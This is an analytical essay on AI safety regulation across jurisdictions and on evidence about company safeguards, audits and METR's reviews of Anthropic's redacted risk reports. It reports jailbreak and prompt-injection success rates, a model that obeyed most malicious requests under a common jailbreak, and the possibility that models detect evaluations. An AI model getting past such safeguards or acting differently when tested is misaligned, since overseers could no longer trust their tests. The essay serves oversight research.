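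The coding also doesn't show what companies do in practice. It would count Japan's procurement guideline as soft law even if every supplier obeyed it, and it would count an unenforced statute as hard law. The researchers learned about actual practice only from interviews with experts, which covered just three countries. An expert on Chile said that a consumer agency's nonbinding recommendation had led commercial chatbots to identify themselves as AI.

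The researchers built their categories partly from the EU AI Act, so the EU was bound to fit them well. They also chose the twenty jurisdictions for variety, so the percentages don't represent countries worldwide. The finding about developers' duties is more reliable than the percentages, because a single clear counterexample would refute it and the experts who reviewed each country had a chance to supply one.

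### Whether EU rules spread abroad

Even if the EU is the only one of the twenty jurisdictions to place broad binding duties on developers, the other nineteen might still benefit from them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford used the term "Brussels effect" to describe how companies adopt EU rules worldwide because running a separate version of the business for Europe would cost more.

The usual example is the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Companies rebuilt their systems for storing data and recording consent, and then had little reason to keep a weaker system for customers elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues cite Christoph (2026), who argues that AI is different because only the paperwork has to differ between markets. But they also cite Iradukunda (2025), who argues that the safety measures in the EU's Code apply to the model itself.

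Each argument is right about some controls. If a developer filters weapons material out of its training data to meet European expectations, users in Nairobi get the filtered model too. The same goes for securing the weights, because a thief can steal them from any data centre. Kenyan officials, by contrast, learn nothing from an incident report to the AI Office unless somebody passes it on. Filters around a chat service are in between, since a company can easily switch them on in one country and off in another.

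A developer can also keep a model out of Europe. In 2024 Meta did not license its multimodal Llama 3.2 models, which handle images as well as text, to people or companies based in the EU. A company with many European customers loses a lot of revenue by withholding a model, while one that gives its model away loses little. The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for paid frontier services, if the EU asks for changes before developers have finished training.

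EU rules can also spread when other legislatures copy them. So far, legislatures have mainly copied the AI Act's category of high-risk uses, and Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that had adopted its category of general-purpose models by name. Bills that copy the Act often stall. Chile's bill, which follows it closely, has been before the legislature since 2024, and two Chilean experts did not expect it to advance in its present form.

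## Evidence on whether the controls are followed and reduce risk

A rule that ties a technical measure to a managerial duty makes people safer only if three premises are true:

1. The technical measure works when a company applies it.
2. The managerial duty causes the company to apply it.
3. Somebody outside the company can tell whether it did.

Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are classifiers, separate models that read a conversation and block requests for dangerous knowledge. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports a test of an early version on 10,000 machine-written prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. Without the classifiers, 86% of the prompts succeeded, and with them 4.4% did. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company left the filters off for eleven months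 in 133 million exchanges with contractors. The public found out because the company disclosed it in August 2026.

The measure seems to work, but the company didn't apply it everywhere, and outsiders learned this only when the company told them. Most of those exchanges presumably had nothing to do with biology, so their number is a poor measure of the danger.

### Whether the technical measures work

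In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that it is often uncertain how well current safeguards prevent harm, and that their effectiveness varies by use and over time. They attributed this partly to developers releasing models so quickly that researchers struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data on them. The full *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 expressed no more confidence. It found that harmful answers had become harder to get, but that users could sometimes still get them by rephrasing a request or splitting it into steps.

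The evidence is much better for some measures than for others. Apart from the test of classifiers, the table follows Bengio and colleagues.

| Measure | Evidence that it works | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Removing weapons material from training data | Makes open-weight models harder to misuse, even after tampering | Developers can't be sure they have found all of it |
| Training models to resist hidden instructions | Developers report fewer successful attacks over time | Persistent attackers still often succeed |
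| Classifiers around a service | Large drop in successful attacks in the 2025 test | They don't protect copies of the model that others run |
| Watermarks | Help to trace AI content when companies use them consistently | Simple editing can remove or forge them |

How good a safeguard looks also depends on how the developer counts. Attackers who hide instructions in a model's input succeed about half the time when they get ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance *p* that one attempt succeeds follows from:

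1 − (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.5, so *p* ≈ 6.7%

A developer could truthfully report either that the model stops 93% of these attacks or that an attacker who keeps trying has an even chance of succeeding. Bengio and colleagues also cite a public contest in which about 1.8 million attempts produced more than 60,000 successful attacks of this kind. Only about one attempt in thirty worked, but an attacker with a script can make thirty attempts in a minute.

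Several measures make harm harder to cause, and a company that leaves them out is taking an avoidable risk. But all this evidence comes from tests, and nobody has a good estimate of how many real attacks or accidents the measures have prevented.

### Whether companies apply them

The broadest rating of companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute's staff sent a survey to each of nine developers and collected evidence on them up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts then graded the companies in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

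| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance | Returned the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F | No |
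| Mistral | F | F | F | F | No |

The reviewers' comments are more useful here than the grades, because several describe gaps between testing and decision-making that could let a company run good tests and then do nothing about the results. At xAI, the reviewers found no procedure that connects crossing a risk threshold to a decision about release. They found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release independently of the executives. OpenAI's leaders can override the group that advises them on safety.

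The five companies that returned the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but the index also gives credit for openness, and returning the survey is one of its 37 indicators. Mistral signed the EU's Code of Practice in 2025, and signatories send their safety frameworks to the AI Office but don't necessarily publish them. Mistral's F for safety frameworks may therefore reflect either poor work or work that the reviewers couldn't see.

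Other reviews of company documents have similar results and the same weakness. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. These criteria are stricter than California's S.B. 53, which lets a developer choose its own thresholds, so a framework that scored 20% could still comply with the law.

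Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored sixteen companies on what they had disclosed about promises they made in 2023. The average score was just over 50%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero on that measure. A company that protects its weights well without disclosing it would also score zero, so actual security is probably better than these scores indicate.

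Some evidence suggests that laws cause companies to write safety documents. At least twelve companies had safety frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year, according to Bengio and colleagues. The Future of Life Institute reports that five large developers published or updated fuller versions as American and European deadlines approached. It is less clear whether the companies also changed their safeguards. Showing that would require comparing similar companies with and without the legal duty, or the same company's engineering before and after the duty applied, and none of these studies makes either comparison.

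### What is known about Chinese developers

None of the three Chinese companies in the index had published a safety framework by June 2026. The reviewers attributed the companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than their own initiative. They called Z.ai's deference to government guidance "complete passivity". DeepSeek's policy on releasing weights came out in December, too late to count.

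Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored well below Meta overall but above it on current harms, where reviewers look at models instead of documents. Both got C- in this area, which includes four safety benchmarks along with privacy, watermarking and military use, while Meta got D-. The two companies' results are roughly what one would expect when their government tests chatbots' answers before launch and doesn't ask for a public framework. The companies send their safety assessments to the regulator, so a foreign reviewer can't tell whether they are thorough.

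None of the three pass marks in China's filing standard measures resistance to jailbreaks, so a company could meet all of them with a model that is easily jailbroken. In September 2025 the US government's testing centre, CAISI, reported that the most secure DeepSeek model it had tested complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. CAISI works for a government that competes with China, and it tested downloaded weights without the filters on DeepSeek's own service, but the gap is too large to be explained by the choice of questions.

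### Anthropic's pause promise and its acceleration threshold

A managerial duty constrains a company most when it requires something the company would rather not do. The clearest example was in Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company to stop developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026, and the new version no longer includes a unilateral promise to pause (Anthropic, 2026).

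The company's reasons were competition and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument is serious, because if the most careful developer stops alone, less careful ones take the lead, and the world may be no safer. But competitors were always likely to be close behind when a pause became necessary, so the company has dropped the promise in the situation it was written for. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped such pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement.

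Anthropic broke no law by doing this, because S.B. 53 lets a developer change its framework. The duty to follow the framework covers only the commitments still in it, so a developer can reduce its legal obligations by weakening or removing commitments.

In exchange, the company took on more reporting duties. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists sections on regular risk reports, redactions and outside review, and an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors. The changelog in version 3.4 records four more revisions by 8 July, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes. An outsider checking compliance first has to find out which version applied on which day.

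Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the new threshold. Anthropic meets it if the company observes or expects capabilities improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research, and if the speed-up plausibly comes from AI rather than, say, more chips. In early November, the company warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

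The threshold led to a public statement that investors and governments could use. It didn't stop any training, because the earlier promise to pause no longer applied. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has instead asked governments to limit how fast AI can improve itself. Such a limit would also bind his competitors, but no government has passed one so far.

### What METR could check at Anthropic

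METR's several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best test so far of whether an outsider can tell what a company does. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the February report that the risk from automated research was low but found the evidence for this inadequate. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review and didn't remove anything from it.

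For its November review, METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The public version described a significant speed-up from AI, but below a factor of two, which would mean that models gain twice as much capability per month as they used to. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company considered this more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the real factor was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

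The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but left out its staff's uncertainty, so a reader would have concluded that the threshold was still some way off. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

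METR's own estimate is also uncertain. Most of its team thought that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A composite of many benchmarks gave a factor of 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about task difficulty give factors from 1.1 to 2.9. The policy uses a different baseline, the fastest sustained earlier period, so the factor under the policy would be lower if METR's baseline includes a slow stretch, which METR considers possible. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. That is probably right for a threshold that also counts expected progress, but a strict measurement couldn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed it.

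Readers can't settle the question either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". In response, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

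A committee of the British House of Commons then asked why the report was redacted. In a reply dated 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, said the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and declined to share the full report. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify, described this as a trade-off that the company continues to assess, and broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

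The company's reason has some merit as a safety argument, since describing how to speed up AI research could speed it up elsewhere. But the company could give the same reason for redacting a merely embarrassing fact, and only METR and Anthropic can tell which kind of fact was removed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all and suggests that Congress should see the full version. Giving it to an authority that must keep it confidential would address the concern about competitors. The EU's AI Office can already demand information from developers under a duty of confidentiality.

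An outsider can therefore detect a misleading statement if the company grants eleven weeks of access to internal data, but everyone else has to trust that outsider. Surveys are a poor substitute for this kind of review. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about twelve times faster at their own work, which is six times METR's figure for the company's models.

### Evidence from quality, security and pollution audits

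Older industries have tried the same pairing for decades, and researchers have measured the results.

Quality management standards are the closest parallel to Article 17 of the EU AI Act. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared Californian companies that adopted the ISO 9001 standard with similar companies that didn't, nearly 1,000 in all. The adopters were more likely to survive, and those that survived grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries didn't. ISO 9001 is meant to make products consistent, not to protect workers, so one shouldn't expect a large effect on injuries. Still, it would be optimistic to assume that a certified management system makes an AI product safe as a side effect.

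The British government reports that organisations with the controls of its Cyber Essentials information security scheme make 92% fewer insurance claims. The scheme requires five basic measures, such as firewalls and prompt security updates. Some of the difference must come from selection, because firms that seek certification were probably more careful already. The measures are well understood and easy to check, so they are a better guide to securing a data centre than to aligning a model.

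Evidence from hospitals suggests that making a procedure compulsory may do little to reduce harm, even when compliance is reported to be high. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a surgical checklist at eight hospitals around the world, and deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Ontario then pressed all its hospitals to use such a checklist and to report publicly how often they did. Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 of these hospitals, which reported using the checklist in nearly every operation. Deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The Ontario hospitals may have had less room to improve, or staff may have ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist was supposed to start. Similarly, a developer's record that it held a risk review may not show that staff properly discussed the risks.

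*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an unusually good experiment on outside checks, run with regulators in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

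This is directly relevant to AI, where developers choose their evaluators and often pay them. Repeat measurement carries over least well. A second inspector can put a probe in the same chimney, but a second evaluator may get a different result from the same model because they use different tools or instructions, or because the model detects that it is being tested. Assigning evaluators by lot would also be difficult while so few organisations can test a frontier model, but neither problem would prevent paying them from a central fund.

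### What compliance costs, and whether paperwork displaces safety work

The European Commission estimated the cost of the AI Act's high-risk rules in its 2021 impact assessment. For an average system worth €170,000, meeting the requirements would cost the supplier €6,000 to €7,000, and verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs are about 5% to 9% of the system's price. A company that uses the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

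The study behind the assessment gives a much larger figure. It estimates that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Medical device makers already have such a system, and a large software firm can spread the cost over many products. For a start-up whose only product is a €170,000 AI system, the set-up alone would cost more than the product. These forecasts predate the rules and exclude the duties on general-purpose models, which lawmakers added later.

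Compliance takes time as well as money. Critics of these rules argue that paperwork displaces safety work, because an engineer documenting one test could be running another. The objection is strongest when nobody reads the documents. It also applies to requirements that nobody yet knows how to meet, such as reliable alignment.

The usual reply is that writing risks down forces a company to examine them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because the August edition contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company didn't have to disclose. The 186-page edition discloses that bioweapon filters were missing and, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

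The reply works for documents with facts that people can check or act on. Customers and regulators can use a figure like 133 million exchanges to ask what went wrong, but they can't do that with a statement that the company takes safety seriously. Regulators could therefore answer much of the objection by asking for fewer documents and more numbers in each.

### Comparisons that the evidence can't support

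Most of the rules are too new for anyone to judge which country's controls work best. California's and South Korea's laws are less than a year old, and New York's law and the EU's high-risk rules don't apply yet. China's filing procedure has run since 2023, but the authorities don't publish the assessments.

Company grades can't replace evidence on whether national controls are followed and reduce risk. In the AI Safety Index, the five American-owned developers average 1.8 on a scale where an A is 4, and the three Chinese developers average 0.7. But the American scores range from 2.7 for Anthropic to 0.65 for xAI, which scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Mistral, which came last, is the only European company in the sample, so its grade provides very little evidence about European law. All these companies also sell in several countries and are subject to several sets of rules, so nobody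 can attribute a company's practices to any one set.

A country could have laws and institutions for AI safety and never use them, so counting them doesn't measure whether controls are followed. For its November 2026 report, the World Internet Conference rated the readiness of 24 countries on 22 indicators and found most of them stronger on institutions than on testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The organisers warn against reading the results as a ranking.

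Waiting for catastrophes wouldn't settle the matter either, because they are rare. Suppose a country has 20 frontier developers and two years pass without a disaster, which makes 40 developer-years. The highest yearly risk *p* per developer that is still consistent with this record, at the usual 95% level, is:

(1 − *p*)^40 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 7%

The record could thus be clean even if the risk were higher than anyone would accept from an airline or a power station. Researchers will learn more from common, less serious harms. The EU's rules take effect on staggered dates, so researchers could, for example, compare complaints about hiring software before and after December 2027. They need figures from before the rules start, and they have about a year left to collect them.
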